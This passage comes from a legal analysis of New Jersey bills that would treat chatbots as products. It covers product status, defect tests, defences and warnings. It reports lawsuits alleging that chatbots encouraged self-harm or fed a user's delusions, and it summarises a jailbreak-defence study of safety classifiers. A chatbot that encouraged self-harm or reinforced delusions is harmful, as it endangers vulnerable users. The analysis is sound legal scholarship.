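The model also requires a price that can rise with the risk. Many people use chatbots for free, so they would not see a higher price. A provider could respond by limiting free use, showing more advertisements or withdrawing the riskiest features, but those changes would affect careful and careless users alike.

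Users can often protect themselves, such as by checking medical advice with a pharmacist. NetChoice told Illinois legislators that what a chatbot does depends heavily on what its users type. Shavell finds that when customers can take precautions, strict liability works well only with a defence of contributory negligence, under which injured people who were careless lose their claims. Section 4 includes no such defence, though existing law may provide one.

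Even that defence does not solve the problem for durable goods such as lawn mowers. An owner who knows that the maker will pay for any accident has no financial reason to mow less often. A chatbot with a flat monthly fee is similar, since the user pays the same for five minutes a day as for five hours. Shavell finds that when customers also misjudge the risk of a durable product, none of the liability rules he considers leads to the best result.

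The worry about careless users is more convincing for some injuries than others. If a provider had to cover losses from bad investment advice, a user would have less reason to check the advice. But the prospect of damages would not make anyone indifferent to suicide or psychosis. Shavell notes that his result about misjudged risks holds only for harm that money can compensate. If people underestimate a risk of death, they will take too much of that risk even under strict liability. This limitation is serious here because suicide is among the harms that EPIC's testimony on A5607 emphasised.

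Finally, the model includes benefits to customers but not to anyone else. A chatbot that persuades a man with tuberculosis to see a doctor also protects his family and colleagues, who pay the provider nothing. Suppose using the chatbot is worth $10 to him and $5 to other people, and its full cost is $12. He ought to use it, but he won't at a price of $12. Strict liability would charge the provider for the injuries its chatbot causes without paying it for these benefits to others, so people could end up using the chatbot too little. Chatbots also harm people who do not use them, which is a reason to want less use, and nobody has good estimates of either effect.

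### Bill A5090 and reasonable efforts

Unlike Section 4, New Jersey bill A5090 would let a company defend itself by showing that it had been careful. As introduced by its sponsor, Andrew Macurdy, the New Jersey Legislature's *GAI Accountability Act* (2026) would make the owner, operator or developer of a generative AI platform liable for failing to prevent the platform from engaging in listed conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The listed crimes include murder, assault, theft by deception and creating child sexual abuse material. The bill would also cover information that helps a user commit one of those crimes, unless substantially similar information is publicly available elsewhere.

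Under A5090, the company would have an affirmative defence if it had used "reasonable efforts" to prevent the violation. The defendant ordinarily has to prove such a defence, so the Attorney General would not have to show that the company was careless. In that respect the bill is stricter than negligence, though it is more lenient than Section 4. In the worked example, a provider that had bought A could probably show reasonable efforts and would owe nothing for the remaining injuries, much as under negligence.

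A5090 would do little directly for an injured user, because only the Attorney General could enforce it and it creates no claim for damages. It would also not apply to many of the injuries that Section 4 covers. For example, an unintentional error about painkillers is probably not one of the listed crimes.

On 19 October, the day of the committee vote on A5607, an Assembly committee discussed A5090 but did not vote on it. According to *Macurdy AI bills draw warnings about costs, rapidly advancing AI models* (Seewald, 2026), Macurdy argued that companies will "take stronger measures" if civil liability affects their profits. That is true only if the liability is large enough. At A5090's penalty of $20,000 per violation, a safeguard that costs $4 million a year would have to prevent at least 200 violations a year to pay for itself. If each of the ten injuries in the example counted as one violation,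 the provider would owe $200,000 without the safeguard, much less than the cost of preventing the injuries.

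## Whether a chatbot is a product

An injured chatbot user in New Jersey can already bring a product liability claim, but it will fail unless the court finds that a chatbot is a product. Section 4 of the bill would settle that question in the user's favour. How much this would help users depends on how courts would rule without the bill, and they have decided very little so far.

### Why the label matters

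The charger's maker is strictly liable, while the electrician is liable only for negligence, partly for practical reasons. A factory that makes a million identical chargers can test the design once and add the cost of rare injuries to the price. An electrician works on one customer's wiring at a time, and the customer pays for skilled work, not a guaranteed result. Courts generally apply the negligence standard to information as well, mainly because authors and publishers might give up on useful books if they had to compensate every reader who acted on a mistake.

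A chatbot resembles a product because a company builds it and distributes it to millions of people. It also resembles a service, because it performs tasks on request, and information, because that is most of its output.

Whether a court classifies a chatbot as a product or a service can also affect how early a case ends. Warnick (2026) writes in *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability for a New Generation of Products* that technology companies have relied for years on the premise that software is a service. On that view, ordinary negligence and the "as-is" disclaimers in the terms of use govern any dispute over the software's output. A company that persuades a judge that its software is a service can have a product claim dismissed before any expert examines the software.

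New Jersey courts have sometimes looked past the form of a transaction. In *Cintrone v. Hertz* (1965), the state's Supreme Court extended strict liability to a company that rented out trucks instead of selling them. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), it allowed a woman who blamed a permanent-wave lotion for injuries to her scalp to sue the beauty salon without proving negligence, although she had paid for a treatment, not the lotion. (The court said it would not treat doctors and dentists the same way.) A user's lawyer could cite both cases against a provider that charges a subscription and calls its chatbot a service. However, both cases involved tangible goods, which limits how well they apply to a chatbot.

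### The test in the Restatement

The NJPLA does not define "product", as Judge Cheryl Krause noted in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). She was writing for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New Jersey. She added that the state's courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the 1998 successor to the volume that contains Section 402A.

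Under section 19 of the newer Restatement, a product is "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Tangible personal property means things that people can touch and move, such as cars and tins of soup. Other items, such as buildings and electricity, are products if their distribution and use are "sufficiently analogous" to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products, even when a business sells them.

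A chatbot is intangible, so a user would have to argue that it is analogous to ordinary goods. The analogy is fairly good for distribution, since a provider advertises one standard chatbot to the public and the customer cannot inspect or negotiate over its design. It is weaker for use, because a provider can change a chatbot overnight, while a charger stays the same after the sale. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question may also get different answers.

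UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* quotes the Restatement's note that "numerous commentators" had urged courts to treat software as a product. The Restatement's notes also suggest borrowing a distinction from commercial law, under which mass-marketed software counts as goods and software written for a particular customer counts as a service. The distinction does not help much with ChatGPT, which is mass-marketed but generates each answer for a particular customer.

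### Books and the ideas in them

Even if a chatbot is a product, the information it gives may not be. The best-known case on this point is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants, and they sued the book's American publisher.

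The court distinguished the book as an object from the ideas in it. The paper and print may be a product, so a reader whose hands were burned by toxic ink could presumably sue under strict liability. But the alleged defect was in the ideas, which are not a product. The judges worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing knowledge. The readers' negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

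The readers' best precedents were decisions in which several courts had held a maker of aeronautical charts strictly liable after pilots relied on faulty charts and crashed. The Ninth Circuit accepted those decisions, but it compared a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It also remarked that software might be treated like the charts if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

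The man in the earlier example, who ate a poisonous mushroom on a chatbot's advice, is in almost the same position as the readers in *Winter*. A provider would say that he acted on false information. He would reply that no author wrote the sentence that misled him, and that a program generated it in response to his question, much as a compass needle responds to a magnetic field. This reply is reasonably strong when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a species is poisonous. It is weaker when someone asks whether to leave a marriage, because that question has no correct answer.

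*Winter* does not bind New Jersey courts, and its argument that strict liability could discourage authors applies only partly to software. But a provider that feared such liability might well block medical questions altogether, which would also deprive people of useful information.

### The algorithm in Rodgers v. Christie

The closest New Jersey case is about the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that helps the state's judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, developed it to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. June Rodgers sued after her son was murdered, allegedly by a man whom a state court had released a few days earlier. Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quotes the trial judge's finding that the assessment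 "merely informs a judge's decision".

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the product claim, and the Third Circuit affirmed. Both sides accepted the definition in section 19. Krause wrote that the assessment did not meet that definition because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because the assessment was neither tangible property nor anything like it.

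Someone suing over a chatbot could usually show that it was commercially distributed. Providers sell subscriptions, and they usually offer free versions to attract paying customers or advertisers. The Restatement treats businesses that give products away for promotion as commercial distributors. A volunteer who posts a free chatbot online would have a better argument for not being one. Rodgers did not contest the issue of commercial distribution on appeal, so the court had no reason to examine it closely.

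The other reason is a more serious obstacle. Krause described the assessment as an algorithm or formula and agreed with the trial judge that "information, guidance, ideas, and recommendations" are not products. She added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns. A chatbot provider could make almost all of the same points, because a chatbot is also a set of mathematical operations that produces information and recommendations.

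A chatbot app differs from the assessment, though. The assessment turns a few facts about a defendant into risk scores, using arithmetic a clerk could do on paper. Barring a calculation error, only its advice could be wrong. A chatbot app may have a faulty age check, a broken parental control or a memory feature that shows one user's secrets to another. Those faults have little to do with ideas, and Krause had no reason to consider them.

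The opinion is also weak authority. The Third Circuit marked it as not precedential, and as a federal court it was only predicting how New Jersey's Supreme Court would rule. Rodgers's brief barely discussed the definition of a product, though Krause noted that the older Restatement, whose examples include tyres, water heaters and chairs, would have helped Rodgers even less. The state's Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled since on whether software is a product, so a trial judge would have to consider *Rodgers* first but could decline to follow it.

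### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on chatbots so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court took the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, as courts must on a motion to dismiss.

According to that account, Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk with chatbots called Characters, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. He mostly used Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few messages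 with a Character he felt he loved, and then died by suicide.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders back and licensed the company's model. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability therefore did not apply. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025 and let most of the case proceed. (She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.)

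Conway found other courts divided on whether online platforms are products. A California state court had called Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in California had compared certain features of social media apps to tangible property. The decision most useful to Garcia came from a Florida trial court. A Lyft driver had hit someone, who sued, claiming that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea in it.

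Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some allegations were about content, such as the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others were about design: the app did not confirm users' ages, did not let users report problems or exclude indecent content, and used Characters with human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

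The line between design and content is clear enough for a missing age check. It is much less clear for human mannerisms, because the order's examples include stuttering and sounds like "Uhm". A company chose to make the Characters talk that way, but the result is still words on a screen. Conway's reasoning makes design and content harder to separate. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but the same is true of nearly everything a chatbot says, since its answers depend on how engineers trained and filtered it. A lawyer can use this reasoning to turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design.

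A chapter in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents *Garcia* as part of a wider change in which courts look at what a particular feature does instead of asking whether software in general is a product. Goldman is more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warning that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope" because nobody knows how such cases will end.

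*Garcia* was settled, along with cases in three other states, before any appeals court could review the ruling, according to scenarica's newsletter article *the warning label*. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of Florida law on untested allegations. New Jersey judges may find it persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Rulings since Garcia

No reported ruling from 2026 seems to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. In February, a California court brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026), but that name is an administrative title and does not decide whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

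In April a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued that the suit should not go ahead alongside a similar one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That argument concerns duplicate lawsuits and has no bearing on whether ChatGPT is a product.

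In March, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes that the verdict was for negligence. The jury could reach it without treating either platform as a product.

Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, partly by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. Conway's distinction is harder to apply in these suits than in *Garcia*, because OpenAI says the chatbot only supplied factual information.

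### Four hard examples

A court that looked only at the form of the transaction could call the same language model a product when someone downloads it and a service when someone uses it through a website. A person who runs the model on their own laptop has a copy that stays the same until they replace it, much like a program on a disc. This is as close as software gets to an ordinary good. A person who uses the website owns no copy, and the provider can alter or withdraw the model at any time.

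That result would be hard to defend, because both people get the same dangerous answer from the same model, and the website's provider has more control over the model's safety than the company whose file is on the laptop. *Cintrone* also suggests that New Jersey courts would give little weight to the difference between owning a thing and paying to use it.

The man with the laptop might have the weaker case under Section 4. Winters and colleagues define a "model" separately, as the system underlying a "chatbot", and under the template only chatbots are products. A company that publishes only a model could argue that it never supplied a chatbot. That argument would be weak if the company had trained the model to converse, because the model would then simulate conversation as soon as anyone ran it.

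A teddy bear with a chatbot inside is clearly a product if its battery burns a child. But if the bear tells a four-year-old where to find matches, *Winter* raises the same difficulty as before, since a book is a tangible object too. Most courts would probably still side with the child. The manufacturer chose to put that chatbot into a toy for small children, and this choice is as much a part of the design as the size of the bear's plastic eyes. If that is right, it is hard to see why the same reasoning should not apply to a phone app for small children.

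In the last and hardest example, a woman asks a chatbot how to clean her bathroom. It gives her twenty sentences of good advice and one that tells her to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner, which produces a poisonous gas. If she complains only that the sentence was false, her claim looks just like the one in *Winter*. She would do better to argue that the provider released the chatbot without any check for dangerous chemical mixtures, which is a design claim under *Garcia*.

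The chatbot's sentence and the injury are the same in both versions, so much depends on how the plaintiff's lawyer writes the complaint. But the design version requires evidence about the system, such as how often the chatbot gives that advice and whether a filter would have caught it. The lawyer would have difficulty presenting a single odd sentence that nobody can reproduce as a design defect.

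### What Section 4 would settle

Section 4 would settle, for chatbots, the dispute over what counts as a product, which Character Technologies lost and the Arnold Foundation won. A provider could no longer escape a product claim by arguing that its chatbot is intangible or that it is a service or a formula. Courts would not need the analogy in section 19 of the Restatement, and it would not matter whether the user downloaded the chatbot or opened it in a browser. The template's declaration has no exception for free chatbots.

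The declaration is less certain to cover a chatbot's answers than its software. A provider could admit that its chatbot is a product but argue that the injury came from ideas, as it did for the readers in *Winter*. But the bill's wording gives users a good reply. Under the template's definition, the product's purpose is to generate sentences, so a dangerous sentence is arguably a malfunction. The duty in Section 4 also concerns injuries from the "use" of a chatbot, and people use one mainly by reading its answers. Most of the harms in EPIC's testimony, from scams to unhealthy attachments, come about through conversation, so Section 4 would cover very little if a court excluded it. Providers would probably lose this argument on statutory interpretation and have to rely on the First Amendment instead.

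The declaration would also treat chatbots differently from other software. It would not cover the assessment in *Rodgers* or a dosage calculator with boxes for the patient's weight and age, because neither simulates conversation. If the calculator and a chatbot gave the same wrong dose, only the chatbot would be a product by statute. A patient who used the calculator would still have to argue from section 19 that it is a product.

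The law might hurt the cases of people injured before it took effect. A provider would argue that the legislature had no need to declare chatbots products if they already were. The usual answer is that legislatures sometimes pass laws to remove doubt. The template's clause preserving existing claims would support that answer if A5607 contains it.

On the narrow reading, the user would still have to prove a defect. Other bills address both product status and defects. The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products and, according to the UIC Law Library, allow claims for design defects, failure to warn and breach of warranty. Illinois Senate Bill 3590 has a similar list, according to Warnick.

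### The European directive

The European Union has already declared software a product in Directive 2024/2853. The directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the rules) include AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive.

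The directive is much closer to the narrow reading of Section 4 than to the broad one, because a claimant has to prove a defect. But courts must presume the defect in some circumstances, such as when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.

The recitals also say that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in *Krone* in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had advised readers to treat pain by applying a dressing of grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a European court would have to decide whether the error was information or a software malfunction, and the directive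 does not say which.

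## When a chatbot would count as defective in New Jersey

On the narrow reading of Section 4, an injured user would still have to prove a defect under the NJPLA. Section 2 of that act, which Justia's *Liability of manufacturer or seller in product liability action* (2024) reprints, makes a manufacturer or seller liable only if the product was "not reasonably fit, suitable or safe for its intended purpose" for one of these reasons:

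- Manufacturing defect: the product deviated from the manufacturer's design specifications, formulae or performance standards, or from otherwise identical units.
- Warning defect: it lacked adequate warnings or instructions.
- Design defect: it "was designed in a defective manner". The act does not define this phrase, so its meaning comes mostly from court decisions.

Two invented cases show how these tests might apply. In one, a lonely 19-year-old student talks to a chatbot every night for six weeks. At first it urges him to call a helpline. By the sixth week it agrees that his life will not improve and encourages him to hurt himself, which he does. In the other, a man with arthritis asks a chatbot how to take methotrexate, which arthritis patients normally take once a week. It tells him to take his 15-milligram dose every day, and he goes to the hospital with bone marrow failure.

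It would rarely help a provider to say that it never intended its chatbot to be a counsellor or a pharmacist. The state's model jury instructions, in New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2010), define a reasonably safe product as one that is safe for its "intended or reasonably foreseeable uses", and any provider can foresee that people will ask about their moods and medicines.

### From Henningsen to the 1987 act

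New Jersey's modern product law began with *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). After the steering failed in a car that Helen Henningsen's husband had bought, the state's Supreme Court let her recover damages from the manufacturer and the dealer without proving that either had been careless. The court relied on an implied warranty, a promise that the law adds to a sale. By 1965 it was calling the rule strict liability, according to the New Jersey Courts' short history *Products Liability* (2020).

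*Suter v. San Angelo Foundry & Machine Co.* (1979), about a worker who hurt his hand in a metal-rolling machine, set out the three kinds of defect that the act later adopted.

The court then went further in two cases. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold their products. The court rejected that defence because, under strict liability, "culpability is irrelevant". In *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a man dived into an above-ground pool, his hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and he hit his head. His expert knew of no above-ground pool with a safer lining, but the court held that a jury could find the pool defective if its dangers outweighed its usefulness.

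The court soon retreated from *Beshada*. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), which concerned an antibiotic that discoloured a child's teeth, the court held that a drug company had to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about, but the company had to prove that the information was unavailable. The legislature cut back *O'Brien* in the 1987 act by giving manufacturers a defence, with a narrow exception, if no safer design was feasible. The committee that considered the act wrote that the act preserved strict liability for defective products, but New Jersey Courts note that judges have since read it as limiting manufacturers' liability.

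On the broad reading, Section 4 would be stricter than New Jersey's product liability law has ever been, because even in *Beshada* the product had to be unsafe.

### Manufacturing defects and the specification of a model

To find a manufacturing defect, jurors compare the finished product with what the manufacturer planned. Under New Jersey Courts' *Manufacturing Defect* (1998), the plan comes from the manufacturer's design specifications or performance standards. If the product differs from the plan, jurors decide whether the difference made it not reasonably safe. How careful the manufacturer was does not matter at either step, so this is the purest form of strict liability in the act.

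A language model has no specification as exact as a charger's engineering drawings. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text and then adjust it by rewarding better answers, which produces a file of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. A court would have to decide what the model's specification is.

One candidate is the model file itself. Every copy is the same, so a deviation would occur only if something went wrong when the provider ran it. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic described three server faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse, including one that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. If a fault like that had changed "weekly" to "daily", the arthritis patient would have a good manufacturing-defect claim. Neither he nor the student would have one if their answers came from the model as its developer released it.

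A published behaviour policy, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a more useful candidate for plaintiffs. OpenAI wrote in 2025 versions of the Model Spec that its models should not encourage self-harm. If that is a "performance standard", a ChatGPT conversation like the student's deviated from it, and he would not have to show that a safer design existed.

The provider would answer that the policy describes a goal without promising that every reply will meet it, and that a fault shared by every copy is a design defect. But the act lists deviation from "otherwise identical units" separately from deviation from the manufacturer's standards, so a product can apparently breach those standards even if every unit does so in the same way. A judge might still be reluctant to accept the student's argument, because it would penalise providers for publishing clear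 policies. The patient's version is weaker, because if a general aim of accuracy were a performance standard, every factual error would be a manufacturing defect.

Internal targets are more precise. If a provider required its model to answer 99.9 percent of dosage questions correctly before release and the model scored only 98 percent, the patient could point to a measurable shortfall. But if the model met the target, the wrong answer he received would be one of the errors the provider had planned for.

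Jurors can sometimes infer that a product was defective without identifying the defect. In *Myrlak v. Port Authority* (1999), a case about a collapsed chair, the state's Supreme Court allowed this inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The student could argue that chatbots without a defect do not encourage self-harm. The patient would find the inference harder to use, because language models make occasional factual errors even when working normally.

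### How juries judge a design

Most chatbot cases would probably depend on whether the design was defective. Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), the usual question is whether the product should have had a particular safer feature. Jurors weigh the safety benefits of the change against its costs and disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness and any new dangers. The plaintiff must prove that leaving the feature out made the product not reasonably safe. Showing that another design was better isn't enough, because several designs can be reasonably safe.

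In unusual cases, jurors apply a fuller risk-utility test. They consider how useful the product is, how likely and serious the injuries are, whether a substitute exists, and whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without making the product useless or too expensive. They also consider whether ordinary users would know of the danger and could avoid it by taking care. The test resembles the Hand formula, except that jurors assume the manufacturer knew of the danger.

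A third test, consumer expectations, would suit the student best. Under this test, a product is defective if it fails to do its job as safely as users reasonably expect, and users do not expect a chatbot to encourage self-harm. New Jersey courts reserve the test for obvious defects, such as a bicycle whose brakes do not hold. The student's lawyer would argue that encouraging self-harm is just as obvious a defect. But preventing it involves compromises, since a chatbot that reacts to every mention of sadness is less useful to people who want to talk about grief. A judge would therefore probably choose one of the tests that weigh risks against benefits.

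A recent case about cars would help chatbot providers. In *Berkoski v. Honda* (2025), the plaintiff claimed that a 2016 Honda CR-V was defective because it lacked a system that warns drivers who drift out of their lane and another that helps steer them back. *Court affirms dismissal of product liability claim over absence of driver assistance* (Salvati, 2025) notes that the plaintiff's expert thought such technology would have prevented the fatal head-on collision. According to CLM, both systems were standard on more expensive CR-Vs and optional on others. The appeals court still ruled for Honda without a trial. It held that the absence of those systems did not make a car defective if it was "otherwise safe and fit for driving", according to the summary published by New Jersey Courts.

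A provider could make the same argument about a safeguard that it offers only to paying customers or that a rival has just invented. The comparison works well for features that protect users from dangers the chatbot did not create, such as an alert to a parent when a teenager mentions suicide. It is much weaker for the student because his chatbot encouraged the harm, which makes his case more like one about a car that steers itself into oncoming traffic.

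### Evidence that a safer design was possible

According to Chambers, the complaint must allege either that the product's risks outweighed its usefulness or that a feasible alternative design would have reduced the harm without substantially impairing the product. The alternative has to be concrete. In *Lewis v. American Cyanamid Company* (Justia), which concerned an insecticide fogger with a flammable propellant, the plaintiff named another propellant, P-22. That was enough to send the case back to a jury to decide whether P-22 was practical.

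The equivalent for a chatbot might be different training, a second program that checks conversations for danger, or a requirement that the chatbot look up doses in a drug database. An expert could also point to a rival chatbot or to the provider's later version. Under New Jersey's evidence rules, plaintiffs can't use later fixes to prove carelessness, but they can use them for some other purposes, which can include showing that a fix was feasible.

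Some of the best public evidence relevant to the student's case comes from OpenAI, a chatbot provider. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes changes the company made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI tested its models on over 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and an automated grader judged whether the answers followed the company's guidelines. The updated GPT-5 model's answers did so 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the previous GPT-5 model. The share of unwanted answers fell by about three-fifths, from 23 percent to 9 percent.

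This would be good evidence that providers could make chatbots substantially safer by October 2025. It does not show how often either model failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations. It also does not show that the newer model would have protected this student. OpenAI's graders applied OpenAI's own standard for a good answer, and the student's expert might use a stricter one.

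His conversation also lasted six weeks. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may weaken. After that, a provider could hardly call the danger unforeseeable. In its October report OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in long conversations selected as likely to cause failures. A safer design therefore seems to have been available by then.

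An alternative design may also use a system the provider already has. In a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, his parents alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but had never stopped the conversation. A detector that already exists is technically feasible. Whether it is practical depends on how many false alarms it raises and what the chatbot does after each one.

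OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among a million users, that is 1,500 people. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing explicit signs | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 9,985 |

About 88 percent of the 11,335 alarms would be false. That matters little if the chatbot responds with a helpline number and a more careful tone, but a great deal if the provider calls the police. Jurors must count the disadvantages of the student's design as well as its benefits, so he should propose a mild response.

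*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) measured these disadvantages for another kind of danger. It tested programs that screen what users type and what Claude answers, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The screens cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also made the model refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7 percent. Self-harm is harder to recognise than a request for a nerve agent, so the success rate may not carry over. But for any safeguard, jurors would need the same kinds of figures on how much harm it prevents, how much it reduces the chatbot's usefulness and how much it adds to running costs.

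The arthritis patient has a simpler case. Omar and colleagues (*Communications Medicine*, 2025) gave six language models 300 short medical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent blood test. The models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in 50 to 82 percent of their answers, depending on the model and the method. Telling the models to use only validated information and admit uncertainty lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, the rate fell from 53 to 23 percent.

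An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so the experiment shows that simple safeguards can help, though they can still leave many errors. The experiment also tested planted falsehoods, not questions about doses. The patient would do better to propose a database lookup, because checking one well-known fact about one drug is a much smaller change than making a language model truthful in general. Methotrexate's official label gives the weekly schedule and warns that people have died after taking the drug daily by mistake.

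All of these experiments date from 2025, and newer models may do better. That would help people injured in 2027 or later, because they could ask for at least what was possible in 2025.

### The three design defences

Justia's *Exemptions from liability* (2020) sets out the three defences to a design claim that section 3 of the act gives manufacturers. Section 4 of A5607 would rule out reasonable care as a defence, but the three defences in the act do not appear in any published wording of the bill. On the narrow reading, they would presumably still apply.

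The most important defence applies if no "practical and technically feasible alternative design" could have prevented the injury while leaving the product able to do its job. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. After *Cavanaugh v. Skil Corp.* (2000), a manufacturer that uses it must prove that the technology of the time allowed no reasonably safer design. The plaintiff must still offer evidence of an alternative. If the manufacturer merely calls that alternative impractical, New Jersey courts treat it as disputing the plaintiff's case rather than raising the defence.

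The defence depends on whether there was a design that would have prevented the particular harm, so a provider can't rely on the general fact that nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes mistakes. A lookup would probably have prevented the patient's harm. The student's provider has a better defence, especially if the student was hurt before anyone had tested safeguards in long conversations.

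The defence has an exception for products like the one the court imagined in *O'Brien*. The defence fails if a judge finds, by clear and convincing evidence, that the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous and has little or no usefulness. The judge must also find that ordinary users would not know of its risks or that it could seriously injure other people. A general chatbot that more than half of New Jersey's residents have used is not useless. The exception might apply to a chatbot built to coach people in starving themselves.

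Another defence covers dangers that are inherent in the product and that ordinary users would recognise. In *Roberts v. Rich Foods, Inc* (1995), a case about an on-board computer that a truck driver could operate while driving, the New Jersey Supreme Court treated a danger as inherent if it comes from a feature that is indispensable to the product's intended use. The court's example, as quoted by New Jersey Courts, is that exposed, sharp blades are indispensable to knives but not to lawn mowers.

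Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so the chatbot's provider would certainly raise this defence. The patient could answer that knowing this is different from recognising that "daily" is wrong. He could also use an exception for dangers that a manufacturer can feasibly eliminate without making the product less useful. The act gives "machinery or equipment" as examples of such products, and a provider would say that a chatbot is neither. The defence does not apply to workplace equipment, so a nurse who got the same answer on a hospital computer would have an easier case than a patient at home.

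In the student's case, the parties would dispute what is essential to a chatbot that people use for company. Warmth may well be essential, and a chatbot that never agreed with its user would be a poor companion. Agreeing that his life will not improve is not essential, unless engineers cannot separate it from warmth and ordinary agreement. OpenAI's results suggest that they can, at least to a large extent.

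The last defence protects unavoidably unsafe products that come with an adequate warning. Medicines are the standard example, since a valuable drug may have side effects that no chemist can remove. Providers could argue that factual errors in language models are also unavoidable. That argument works only for errors that remain after every feasible fix, and only if the warning was adequate.

### Warnings

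A product with no design flaw can still be defective if it lacks a necessary warning. Section 4 of the act (not of A5607), reprinted in Justia's *No liability if warning provided* (2023), defines an adequate warning as one that "a reasonably prudent person in the same or similar circumstances" would have given users. The warning must explain the danger and how to use the product safely, taking into account the intended users' characteristics and what they already know.

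Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* describes the test for failure to warn as closely analogous to negligence. The main difference is who has to prove what the manufacturer knew. Under New Jersey Courts' *Failure to Warn/Instruct* (2000), jurors assume that the manufacturer knew of the danger unless it proves that the danger was unknowable at the time. The law treats the manufacturer as an expert in its field, and complaints from users may be enough to require a warning. A chatbot provider that received dozens of reports about wrong doses could not easily claim that it didn't know of the danger.

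Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. The patient would argue that this notice doesn't warn him about medicines in particular, and that a prudent provider would have put a warning in the answer itself. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma et al., 2025) found that language models included a medical disclaimer in 26.3 percent of their answers in 2022 but in under 1 percent in 2025. A plaintiff could say that providers had removed a warning they once thought worthwhile. A provider might reply that its newer models were more accurate and that people stop reading warnings they see everywhere. A jury could reasonably accept either argument.

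A warning would help the student less. No provider would print "This chatbot may encourage self-harm after several weeks," and any provider that knew enough to write it should have fixed the chatbot. Jurors would probably see his case as a design case. A more realistic warning might tell users that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and suggest starting a new one.

### How much removing reasonable care would change

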